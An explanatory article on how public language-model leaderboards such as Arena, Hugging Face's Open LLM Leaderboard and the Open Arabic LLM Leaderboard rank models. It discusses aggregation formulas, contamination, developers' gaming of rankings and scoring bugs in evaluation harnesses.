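# Live public leaderboards for language models: averaging, gaming and stale results

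## How a live leaderboard turns test results into a ranking

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in response to requests. Hundreds of them exist. A live leaderboard is a public ranking of these models to which the operator continually adds new models and results. Arena, one of the best-known boards, added models to at least one of its rankings every day from 13 to 16 October 2026, including eight to a single ranking on the first day, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

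Most boards rank models by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers, such as a few thousand multiple-choice questions and a count of correct answers. A board's suite is the group of benchmarks it combines into one ranking, and its aggregation rule is the formula for combining them. Some boards have no fixed questions and instead rank models by the votes of people who have compared two answers. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* reserves the word "arena" for these boards.

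According to the same documentation, people most often use a board to find the best model for a particular job. Developers also use the rankings to judge their own work and attract investors. Clémentine Fourrier, who maintained the Open LLM Leaderboard at Hugging Face (a company that hosts openly available models), said in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 interview, that many people used the board to find out whether their training methods worked. She also said that start-ups wrote to thank her team because a high rank had won them a funding round. Large developers pay for this kind of information. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Arena was taking in money at a rate of $100 million a year from a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of its users' judgements. Because a place on a board is valuable,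 developers have a reason to seek one by whatever route is easiest.

### Why anyone wanted a shared test

Until about 2023, anyone comparing two models mostly relied on the developers' own figures. Each developer ran its own tests, with its own prompts and settings. A team at Hugging Face had this problem when it tried to reproduce and compare the results of several published models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the published scores came without code to reproduce them, and that in most cases the developers had picked the prompts or set-up that gave their model its best chance.

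If one developer reports 71 for its model after putting five worked examples in front of every question, and a rival reports 68 with no examples, the examples alone might account for the three-point difference. Running both models through the same procedure ensures only that a difference between their scores doesn't come from a difference in how the developers tested them. The procedure may still be flawed, and its flaws may hurt some models more than others.

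The Hugging Face team opened a small leaderboard and tested several reference models itself, using the same questions in the same order. The board became so popular with outside users that after a month and a half the company asked Fourrier and a colleague to turn it into a proper service. Within about a year it had tested some 7,400 models.

### A board with a fixed suite

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from 2023 to 2025, set the pattern for many later boards, including the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. Users, often hobbyists who had modified another developer's model, submitted models to a queue for testing. Hugging Face ran the tests when its research computers had spare time, and at first it tested models in the order they arrived. Because some users submitted many variants at once, the second version of the board let users vote on which models to test first.

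When a model's turn came, Hugging Face ran it through a harness, which is software that puts benchmark questions to a model and scores the answers. Hugging Face used a single version of a harness written by EleutherAI, a research group, so that every model was tested with the same code and parameters on the same hardware. EleutherAI kept improving its harness, however, and people who ran newer versions themselves got scores that differed from the leaderboard's.

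Small details of a harness can change scores a lot. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the board's harness treated a colon as the end of the answer, which lowered the scores of models that wrote at length. Some models, mostly from the Chinese developer 01-ai, scored 0 for this reason but later did fairly well on a harder mathematics test. The scores were wrong even though the same rule applied to every model.

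Out of the harness comes one score per benchmark, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The aggregation rule then turns the scores into one number. The simplest rule, and the one the board used, is the arithmetic mean. For a model with scores s1 to sn on n benchmarks:

mean = (s1 + s2 + … + sn) / n

The board sorts the models by average score, and a model's position in the list is its rank. Hugging Face gives an example with two benchmarks. Model A scores 0 on the first, where the model must write out its answer, and 52 on the second, where it picks one of two options. Model B scores 10 and 40. Their averages are 26 and 25, so A ranks above B.

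The arithmetic is correct, but the ranking is misleading. Random guessing would score about 50 on the two-option test, so neither model has shown any skill there, while Model B has at least solved a tenth of the other test. To avoid this problem, Hugging Face later averaged normalised scores, on which random guessing earns 0. Other boards use different measures, such as the mean win rate, which averages the share of rival models that a model beats on each benchmark.

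### A board that counts votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* states that the ranking excludes votes cast after the names are visible and votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

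Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes how a model gets onto the leaderboard. The model must be publicly available, either as a download or through a service. Arena adds it to the pool and collects votes until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

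A developer can also enter an unreleased model under an alias, receive the result privately and then withdraw the model. It may do this with several versions before choosing which to release. This private testing later became one of the main complaints about Arena.

What turns votes into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It assigns each contestant one number for its strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two numbers. If d is model A's rating minus model B's, then on the scale that Arena uses:

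P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two models have equal ratings, the formula gives each a one-half chance of winning. With a gap of 200 points, the higher-rated model's chance is about 76%, according to a worked example in notes from the University at Buffalo. The scale comes from chess. Arena multiplies its estimated strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings. This rescaling doesn't change the predictions.

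The leaderboard calculates ratings from votes by running the formula backwards. Suppose A and B have met 100 times, with 60 wins for A, 30 for B and 10 ties. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so A has 65 wins to B's 35. A 65% chance of winning corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(65/35), or about 108 points. Now suppose B leads a third model, C, by the same 108 points. The formula predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time, even if the two have never met. With hundreds of models, no single set of ratings will fit every pair exactly, so the computer looks for the set that makes the whole record of votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

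Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so counts recent games more heavily. This suits people, whose skill changes, but not models with fixed weights. LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, reasoning that the order of the votes shouldn't matter. The ratings became steadier and the margins of error more accurate. LMArena has released the package that computes its rankings, which includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer votes fairly. Anyone can run it on the part of the voting data that the company publishes.

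A higher place on the resulting list can mean only a slightly better chance of winning. On 22 November 2026 the text board of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of the same company's Gemini 4 Argon. Under the formula, a seven-point lead gives an expected share of wins of 51%. Against the model in fifteenth place, at 1,493, the leader's expected share is still only about 55%. It reaches 78% only against models much further down the list, such as the small Granite 4.1 8B at 1,305.

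Ratings also have sampling error, because a few thousand votes fix a rating only roughly. Arena therefore prints a rank interval, called "rank spread", next to each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose margin reaches above the bottom of its own. In one snapshot, a Google model ranked first at 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes, and a Meta model ranked third at 1,511 ± 6. Their margins overlapped by one point, from 1,516 to 1,517, so the first-place model could plausibly have been third. The Meta model's rank interval ran from first to eighth.

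More votes would narrow these intervals, but they would still measure what Arena's visitors prefer on the requests they happen to type. Fourrier called arenas "sociological experiments" for this reason.

### A composite index

In the third type of board, an independent evaluator picks a set of benchmarks, runs them itself and publishes one weighted score, with no public submission queue or voting. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one composite measure. Readers more often see the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on quality, price and speed.

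Version 5 of the index appeared on 27 October 2026. Artificial Analysis says the current version, 5.0.1, has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for 91 tasks in long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 office workflows across simulated business software | 5% |
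| | GDP.pdf | Complete 100 tasks that draw on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to real open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 tasks through a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out 70 scientific research tasks through a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
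| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not inventing answers) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

The leaderboard calculates a weighted mean by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the products. The four categories have equal weight, so the total is the plain average of their scores. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model profiles, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. These scores average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. That total is of little use to someone who wants help with physics, because the model's science score is only half as high.

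The weights are a judgement, and they make some questions count far more than others. CritPt and HLE-Diamond each make up 10% of the index, but CritPt has 40 questions and HLE-Diamond has 1,000, so one CritPt physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for particular professions, with different weights. Its finance and accounting index gives AA-Briefcase 30%, twice its share of the main index.

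AA-Briefcase, one component of the index, produces a rating like Arena's instead of a percentage. Arena relies on people to judge answers, but AA-Briefcase uses LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. The company uses judges from three developers to limit any bias towards models from a judge's own developer. It converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. It also freezes each model's rating on the day the model enters the index.

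When the new version of its index came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus led only three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the remaining six. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trailed Opus by 12 points overall. Anyone can download Kimi's weights or will soon be able to. In the previous version of the index, the best model of this kind trailed the leader by 3 points.

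Each score on such a board is for a model at a particular setting, because many current models let the user choose how much computation to use on an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the eight points between first place and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which came sixth. A month later, Argon was second on Arena's text board, Opus was fifth, and no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen. The first board had tested long tasks with checkable results, while Arena had asked visitors which answer they liked, so I would not take the different rankings as a sign that either board had made a mistake.

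The index is also mainly in English. Artificial Analysis reports scores for Arabic and fifteen other languages separately, using a test with about 400 multiple-choice questions per language.

### Saturation, contamination, gaming and stale results

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from its index for this reason. The company took a milder step with its physics test, leaving out the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

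Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or near copies of them, so the model can score well from memory. It can be accidental, because training data is so large that developers can include a published test without noticing. Hugging Face found that some datasets used to train models to follow instructions contained GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two benchmarks on its own leaderboard. The usual defence is a hidden test set, whose questions the operator does not publish. Private questions or withheld answers now account for 60% of the Artificial Analysis index.

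Gaming means raising a model's place on a leaderboard without a matching gain in its general ability. The crudest method is deliberate contamination, or training the model on the test questions. Developers can also game a leaderboard without seeing the questions, either by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the one that scored highest by luck, or by training a model to answer in the style voters like.

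A stale result is a listed score or rank that no longer describes the current model, test or field. Models that run only on a developer's own servers are especially prone to this, because the developer can change them without telling anyone. In an early case on Arena, OpenAI's GPT-4 service moved automatically from the March version to the June version on 27 June 2023, and Arena kept counting votes for both under one name. When LMSYS separated them that December, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The group could not at first tell whether the model had got worse, the voters had changed or the older version had missed the newer opponents. It put the March version back into Arena, and after 1,000 new votes that version was still doing as well as before.

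## Case history: Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

Hugging Face's leaderboard ran for about two years and used two benchmark suites, one after the other. Its maintainers explained most of their decisions in public posts and argued with users in open discussion threads, so its faults are unusually easy to trace. But the record covers only one leaderboard, and much of it comes from the maintainers themselves. They also often changed several things at once, which makes it hard to say why a particular model rose or fell.

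### The first suite

Fourrier told Latent Space that Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall, who then made up the company's reinforcement learning team, chose benchmarks that kept appearing in the big papers of the time. The board's first four tests were all multiple-choice: MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects), ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible next step in a series of actions) and TruthfulQA (resisting common fallacies and biases).

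Users soon noticed that Meta's LLaMA model, then top of the board, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between the programs used to run the test. On the same questions, one program gave the largest LLaMA 48.8% and another gave it 63.7%.

In autumn 2023 the maintainers added three tests and ran them on more than 2,000 models. Fourrier's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) explained that the original four tests measured mostly knowledge and some reasoning. The new tests were GSM8K (mathematics problems), WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence with one of two words) and DROP (answering questions about a passage, often by counting or subtracting). The rankings of pretrained models, which have learned only from general text, hardly changed. Many larger fine-tuned models,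 which have been trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, changed places. Some of them might have been tuned too closely to the first four tests, but the new tests also covered mathematics, where fine-tuning could have made a real difference to ability.

DROP stayed on the leaderboard for about three weeks. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on every other test, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* describes how the team found the causes. The harness treated a full stop as the end of an answer, so 12.25 was cut off at 12, and no model got a question with a decimal answer right. Models also lost marks if they kept writing after the right answer, because every extra word lowered the score. A separate fault meant that a correct "10" followed by a line break didn't match the "10" in the answer key. Repairing the scores would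 have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, so the team removed the test.

GSM8K stayed, although it also had faults. Besides the colon problem, the maintainers found a bug that had lowered the scores of about 150 models, as a maintainer told a user in Weyaxi's *About GSM8K Scores*.

### How leaked questions spread through merged models

Over the following months, models with seven billion parameters, many of them made by hobbyists, crowded the top of the leaderboard. Some outranked models ten times their size. Many of the small models were merges, which developers make by combining the parameters of two or more models. Merging takes a short script and no further training.

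Part of the explanation emerged in a discussion thread, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Developers were fine-tuning models on these two datasets, both of which contained questions from TruthfulQA. A user looked up the ancestry of the top 20 models and linked eight of them to Nectar, relying on memory for two whose pages were gone. In one line of descent, a developer trained a model called LeoScorpius on Nectar, and another merged it into Trinity. Trinity became the basis of Go-Bruins, which went into a GreenNode model. The GreenNode developers could have inherited the leaked questions without ever opening Nectar.

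The maintainers ran an unfinished detection tool on the suspected models and concluded that the models were contaminated on at least TruthfulQA. They flagged these models and began hiding flagged models by default. It was impractical to check the whole board because the tool needed detailed probabilities that they hadn't saved during the original tests, so they asked users to report suspicious models instead.

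The reports didn't always arrive in time. In rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user described Marcoroni-7B-v3, a high-scoring model that many people suspected of contamination, though nobody had proved it. While it went unflagged, other developers merged it into their own models. It then disappeared from Hugging Face, and the maintainers did not usually flag deleted models, but the models built from it stayed on the leaderboard. Maxime Labonne, a well-known author of guides to merging, replied that all such models should be flagged, "including mine of course".

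Labonne also thought that the merges performed better than uncontaminated models, and several users agreed. One preferred Go-Bruins to every other model for fantasy role-playing, which has little to do with any of the board's tests. A contaminated model can still be good, even if its score is inflated. Another user, who had tried many of these models, guessed that Go-Bruins's score should have been about 66 instead of 75, which would still be high for its size. Nobody retrained the model without the leaked questions to check this guess.

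The maintainers eventually hid all merges by default, including those nobody had accused of anything. In gate369's *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, a developer who had reached first place several times complained that this put honest work in the same category as flagged and deleted models. A maintainer replied that it was almost impossible to know what data had gone into merges of merges of deleted models, and that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, these models' test results often did not carry over to actual use.

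fblgit, a developer with one flagged model, argued that if the maintainers applied the GSM8K accusations consistently they would have to flag the whole top 50, and that they should replace the test. fblgit had an obvious interest in the matter, but the point about the test was sound. Flagging meant checking each reported model by hand, while a new merge took minutes to make.

### A harder suite

By June 2024 the board had drawn more than two million visitors in ten months. That month Hugging Face replaced the entire benchmark suite and gave three reasons. The first was saturation, as models had reached human-level scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. The second was contamination, particularly of GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The third was errors in the tests, including wrong answers in MMLU's key and the colon that had caused some capable models to score zero on GSM8K.

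Fourrier thought the errors also undermined claims that models had overtaken people on MMLU. She told Latent Space that the key had wrong answers for some of the questions people "failed", so a model that scored above humans had learned to predict wrong answers. This isn't always true, since a model could also beat people by knowing more. But if 5% of the key is wrong, no model can score above 95% without giving some of the wrong answers.

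| Suite | Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First, after the removal of DROP | MMLU | Answer questions on 57 subjects, with four options each |
| | ARC | Answer school science questions |
| | HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible next step |
| | TruthfulQA | Avoid common fallacies and biases |
| | WinoGrande | Choose one of two words to fill a gap |
| | GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems |
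| Second, from June 2024 | MMLU-Pro | Answer harder, expert-checked questions with ten options each |
| | GPQA | Answer science questions written by experts with doctorates |
| | MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words |
| | MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from school mathematics competitions |
| | IFEval | Obey exact instructions, such as including a given keyword |
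| | BIG-Bench Hard | Complete 23 varied tasks in logic, arithmetic and language |

Cost also shaped this list. Fourrier put the public price of the necessary hardware at about $100 an hour. Testing a model with seven billion parameters took about two hours and one with 70 billion about twenty, so a single large model would have cost an outside customer about $2,000. Multiple-choice tests need little computation because the harness only has to read the probability the model assigns to each option. The maintainers used only the hardest mathematics problems partly because the full set took too long.

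### Normalised scores

With the new suite came a new aggregation rule, the average of normalised scores. If s is the raw score and c is the score expected from guessing, both out of 100, then:

normalised score = 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c), or 0 if s is below c

On a test where the model writes its own answer, c is 0, so normalising doesn't change the score. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user called schnell18 tried to recompute the listed results of Llama 2 7B. The model's raw score on MMLU-Pro was 18.61. With ten options c is 10, so the normalised score is 100 × 8.61 / 90, or 9.57, which is the figure on the board. The IFEval score was harder to explain. Another user eventually worked out that the board was probably averaging two measures of success, a step that schnell18 had not found in the instructions.

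The rule reverses the ranking in Hugging Face's example. Model A scores 0 on the written test and 52 on the two-option test, while Model B scores 10 and 40, so A leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. On the two-option test c is 50, so A's 52 becomes 100 × 2 / 50, or 4, and B's 40 becomes 0 because it is below chance. The normalised averages are therefore (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 for A and (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 for B.

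The reversal depends on setting below-chance scores to zero. Without that step, B's 40 would become −20, its average would be −5, and A would lead by more than before. Setting the score to zero makes sense if B was guessing and had bad luck, as Hugging Face assumed. But on a test with a thousand questions, 40% would be far too low to blame on bad luck, and a maintainer would do better to look for a fault in the scoring.

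Normalising also gives more weight to tests with fewer answer options. Above the level of chance, each raw point becomes 2 normalised points on a two-option test and about 1.1 on a ten-option test. The formula does not account for difficulty, although Alina Lozovskaia, one of the maintainers, said in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* that the method gives more weight to harder tests, on which models score close to random.

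Normalising does give a truer picture of which tests are hard. On raw averages, MMLU-Pro looked like one of the two hardest tests in the suite. After normalisation, GPQA took its place, because most models did little better than guessing on GPQA.

### How the ranks moved

Some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places between the two versions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct started in first place with an average of only 43.02, followed by Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct with 36.67. Five of the new top ten, including these two, had ranked fairly similarly on the old board.

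Latent Space thought the big moves most likely happened because some models had fitted the old tests too closely or trained on their questions. That probably explains some of them. But Hugging Face had also changed the skills it tested, the averaging rule and the harness, which could now give chat models questions in their chat format. Any of these changes could have moved a model down 50 places, even if it had never been trained on a test question.

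The mathematics results were easy to misinterpret. Some models with high scores on GSM8K scored almost nothing on the new MATH test, which looks like a sign of contamination. Chat models also sometimes did much worse on MATH than the models they came from. The maintainers suggested that chat training might make a model too wordy and so damage its mathematics. Eight months later they discovered that the test's scoring was also faulty.

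To get credit on MATH, a model had to introduce its answer with a set phrase, which it could copy from five worked examples in the prompt. If it used different wording, the harness often found no answer and marked it wrong. The harness also did not accept 0.333333 as a form of 1/3. SandInTheDunes's *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* had reported strangely low results for a Qwen model, and the maintainers had answered that such models weren't following the format of the examples. This was true, but readers took the MATH column as a measure of mathematical ability.

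Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the team replaced the scoring program and re-scored all 3,751 models on the second board. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324, or 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read. The top four places on the overall board stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

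Since MATH was one of six tests, a gain of 30 points on it would have added only 5 points to a model's average, but thousands of models had such similar scores that a few points could move a model hundreds of places. The board had therefore ranked many models well below where their answers should have put them for eight months. DROP, GSM8K and MATH had all had much the same problem: the harness misidentified where an answer began or ended, which mostly hurt models with a particular style of writing each time.

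### Managing the queue

The maintainers also tried to steer attention away from the many model variants. Some high-ranking models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of merging and fine-tuning, yet few people used them. In June 2024 Hugging Face introduced a "maintainer's choice" list, for which its staff and users picked models from established companies, research groups and respected individuals. It gave these models priority for testing.

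The list and the users' votes on the queue helped the board use its computing time on models that people wanted to know about, but neither helped identify inflated scores. The board still relied on developers to label their own merges, and a user complained in fblgit's *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that some did not. A maintainer offered to flag any examples that users reported, which was how the first board had worked. Lozovskaia told InfoQ that no automatic method of detecting contamination was well established yet.

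### Retirement and what came after

In mid-2024 Fourrier was working on a third version. She expected models to master IFEval soon and GPQA to leak eventually, and she wanted to add a test of sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. No third version appeared, and on 14 March 2025, a month after the mathematics correction, Ben Burtenshaw of Hugging Face announced in a post that the board was "completed, retired, dead". By then it had tested more than 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page.

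Burtenshaw gave no technical reason. The post recommended Chatbot Arena and several specialised boards, and argued that sharing the work among many groups was more sustainable than relying on one company to test every model. One user replied angrily that the remaining boards listed mainly the big providers' models, and that people who trained their own now had nowhere to compare them. This was a real loss, because Hugging Face had tested hobbyists' models for free and under the same conditions as Meta's.

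Hugging Face's next large project left the testing to others. *Community Evals* (February 2026) announced that each benchmark's page on the company's site could now host its own leaderboard. The benchmark's owner publishes a file specifying how to run the test. Anyone can then submit a score for any model, with a link to the evidence, and the site keeps a dated history of every change. A badge marks reproducible results. Two of the first three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, came from the retired leaderboard's second set of benchmarks.

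Community Evals brings back the developer-reported scores that the original leaderboard had replaced, but adds a common specification and a record of who submitted each result. Developers can also hide results for their own models, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) pointed out. Hugging Face said that the system "makes the game visible", but acknowledged that it would not prevent saturation or stop anyone from training on test questions.

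Hugging Face still publishes combined rankings. Its *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) combines results from 11 benchmarks, covering mathematics and knowledge as well as areas such as coding, vision and agentic tasks. Like the old board, it lists only open models.

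## Case history: the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard and its successors

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but every benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard was in English. A school or bank in Cairo couldn't tell from a high rank there whether a model could write correct Arabic. Arabic also has features that general language-model tests tend to miss. Its words take many forms, and most speakers write in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of schools and newspapers, but speak dialects that vary by region.

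Arabic leaderboards existed before 2024. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2* (2025), many covered a single task, often to demonstrate their creators' own benchmark. For others, developers ran the tests themselves and uploaded a file of scores, so nobody could be sure the scores were genuine. Anyone who wanted to compare all the available models had to pay for the computing or trust the developers' figures.

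### Version 1

The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard launched in May 2024 and ran the tests itself. Middle East AI News' *Hugging Face introduces new Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* reported that researchers from the Arabic AI Initiative (2A2I), a community group, built it with support from Hugging Face and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi research institute that also develops language models. It had 14 benchmarks, covering tasks such as reading comprehension, question answering and sentiment analysis (for example, deciding whether a review is favourable).

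By early 2025 more than 180 organisations had submitted over 700 models to the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard. More than half of these had fewer than seven billion parameters. Over 70% were chat or fine-tuned models and only 11% were pretrained, a mix much like that on its English counterpart.

In a post on Hugging Face's *Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard* page, Ali El Filali, one of the leaderboard's maintainers, admitted suspecting many models' results, especially on boards in languages other than English, but named none. Another post gave a little evidence. Further fine-tuning seemed to improve models on boards that score multiple-choice answers. But on AraGen, an Arabic board where models write out their answers and an LLM judge grades them, the fine-tuned Qwentile2.5-32B did slightly worse than the Qwen model it came from. This suggests that the gains on multiple-choice tests had not carried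 over to writing, though the drop was not statistically significant and so doesn't show that fine-tuning did any harm.

### What version 2 dropped, kept and added

On 10 February 2025 the maintainers replaced most of the suite, partly because models of various sizes were scoring close to full marks on ACVA, a test of knowledge of Arab culture, and ToxiGen, a test about hateful language.

The other reason was that much of version 1 had been translated from English, often by machine, and the questions could be awkwardly worded or have little to do with life in an Arabic-speaking country. The maintainers removed the machine-translated tasks and looked for tests that people had written in Arabic or at least translated by hand. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, says this move reflects a consensus among researchers against translated content.

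| Benchmark | Status in version 2 | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AlGhafa | Kept in part | Six native Arabic tasks, such as sentiment analysis and checking facts |
| Arabic EXAMS | Kept | High-school exam questions |
| ArabicMMLU | Added | Nearly 15,000 questions in 40 subjects, from school exams in Arab countries |
| ArbMMLU-HT | Added | The English MMLU's 57 subjects, translated by people |
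| MadinahQA | Added | Questions on Arabic language and grammar |
| AraTrust | Added | 522 questions on safety and truthfulness, written by people |
| ALRAGE | Added | Questions that the model must answer in writing, using passages from Arabic books |

The board also kept two reading tasks from Meta's Belebele benchmark, one in Modern Standard Arabic and one in dialects. The published scores have no separate column for them, so the board probably counts them as part of AlGhafa.

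ALRAGE is the only one of the seven that isn't multiple-choice. A Llama model wrote its questions and reference answers based on 40 Arabic books, and native speakers checked them. The model under test receives a question and passages that a search program picked out, and writes an answer. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the answer with the reference and scores it from 0 to 10.

A single judge may favour models from its own developer, and a Qwen model did come to lead the board on ALRAGE with 80.66. But when Singh, Garikipati and colleagues (2026) ran the test on DeepSeek-R1, a model from a different company, in *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling*, it scored 86.34. If the judge is biased towards Qwen, models from other developers can still score higher.

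Since the change of suite, two scores labelled `arabic_mmlu` can come from entirely different questions, depending on which version of the harness produced them. SemanticDiff's *Update arabic_evals.py*, a record of the harness code, shows that the maintainers renamed the old `arabic_mmlu` test `arabic_mmlu_mt`, to make clear that it was machine-translated, and gave the old name to the new test based on Arab school exams.

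Other leaderboards may still use a test after one drops it. Eight months later, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) introduced another Arabic leaderboard, for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and included ACVA as one of its five benchmarks.

### Does it matter whether the questions are native?

Even a perfect Arabic translation of a question about American constitutional law is still about American law. Another post on Hugging Face's page for the Arabic board describes a project in which more than 200 people reviewed MMLU questions and marked those that required regional or cultural knowledge. Of the marked questions, 85% required Western knowledge. ArbMMLU-HT also takes its questions from MMLU, so human translators could not have corrected this reliance on Western knowledge.

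The choice of test also affects which models score well. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry) describes a later Stanford leaderboard that ran both the native and the translated test on the same models. *AQL-Lite* (Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane, 2026) reproduces scores from that leaderboard, some of which are shown below.

| Model | ArabicMMLU (native) | ArbMMLU-HT (translated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
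| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 78.4 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76.9 | 78.3 | −1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73.4 | 68.6 | +4.8 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.4 | 57.1 | +12.3 |
| Jais-adapted 70B | 63.9 | 57.1 | +6.8 |

ALLaM and Jais, two models built or adapted for Arabic, do much better on the native questions. ALLaM trails Llama 4 Scout by 11.5 points on the translated test but by only 4.0 on the native one. A board that used only translated tests would make such models look considerably weaker.

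Some of the difference must come from the subjects, because ArabicMMLU includes Arabic grammar and Islamic studies, which MMLU does not. At least one model is an exception. Falcon-H1-Arabic 34B, which TII trained for Arabic, scored 71.6 on the native test and 78.0 on the translated one, according to Singh and colleagues.

Questions written originally in Arabic may still not test the Arabic that people speak. Critics of version 1 had asked for more dialect, and version 2 offers little beyond one of the Belebele tasks. Boukhalfa and colleagues further trained a general-purpose Google model on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text, after using a classifier to filter out dialect. In their own tests, the model scored 74.8 on version 2's suite, and 75.3 after a final round of training on instructions. Either score would have placed it about eighth on the board in spring 2026,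 but its developers warn against assuming that it handles dialects well.

### The AlGhafa fault

While preparing version 2, the maintainers found that the harness had been incorrectly scoring AlGhafa, one of the board's main tests. The harness checked the wording of the model's chosen answer when it should have checked the answer's position in the list of options. The fault went unnoticed for months because it caused no crashes or obviously absurd scores.

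The fault changed the scores of some weaker models by up to 20 points but hardly affected stronger ones. Hugging Face reports "score drops" without saying whether the fault or its repair caused them. If version 1 weighted its 14 benchmarks equally, a 20-point error on one would have moved a model's average by about 1.4 points.

The fault hardly mattered at the top of the table, but it affected comparisons between small models, which are the ones that matter to people who need a small model. More than half of the 700 models had fewer than seven billion parameters.

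### New leaders in a smaller field

When version 2 opened, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct took first place, ahead of calme-2.1-qwen2.5-72b, a fine-tuned version of an Alibaba model. Among pretrained models, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B overtook its successor, Qwen2.5-72B.

Llama 3.3 may have been better at real Arabic and trailed only on translated questions, but other changes between the versions could also have altered the order. The maintainers had tested only about 80 models on version 2, compared with more than 700 on version 1, and a few of the 80 were too new to have appeared on the old board. They had also corrected the AlGhafa fault and begun using the models' own chat formats in some of the tests.

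Hugging Face compared its new ranking with two other Arabic boards, AraGen and one run by the company Scale. Llama 3.3 came first on AraGen and third on Scale's board. These results are mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered five models, and the boards hadn't all tested the same version of one of them.

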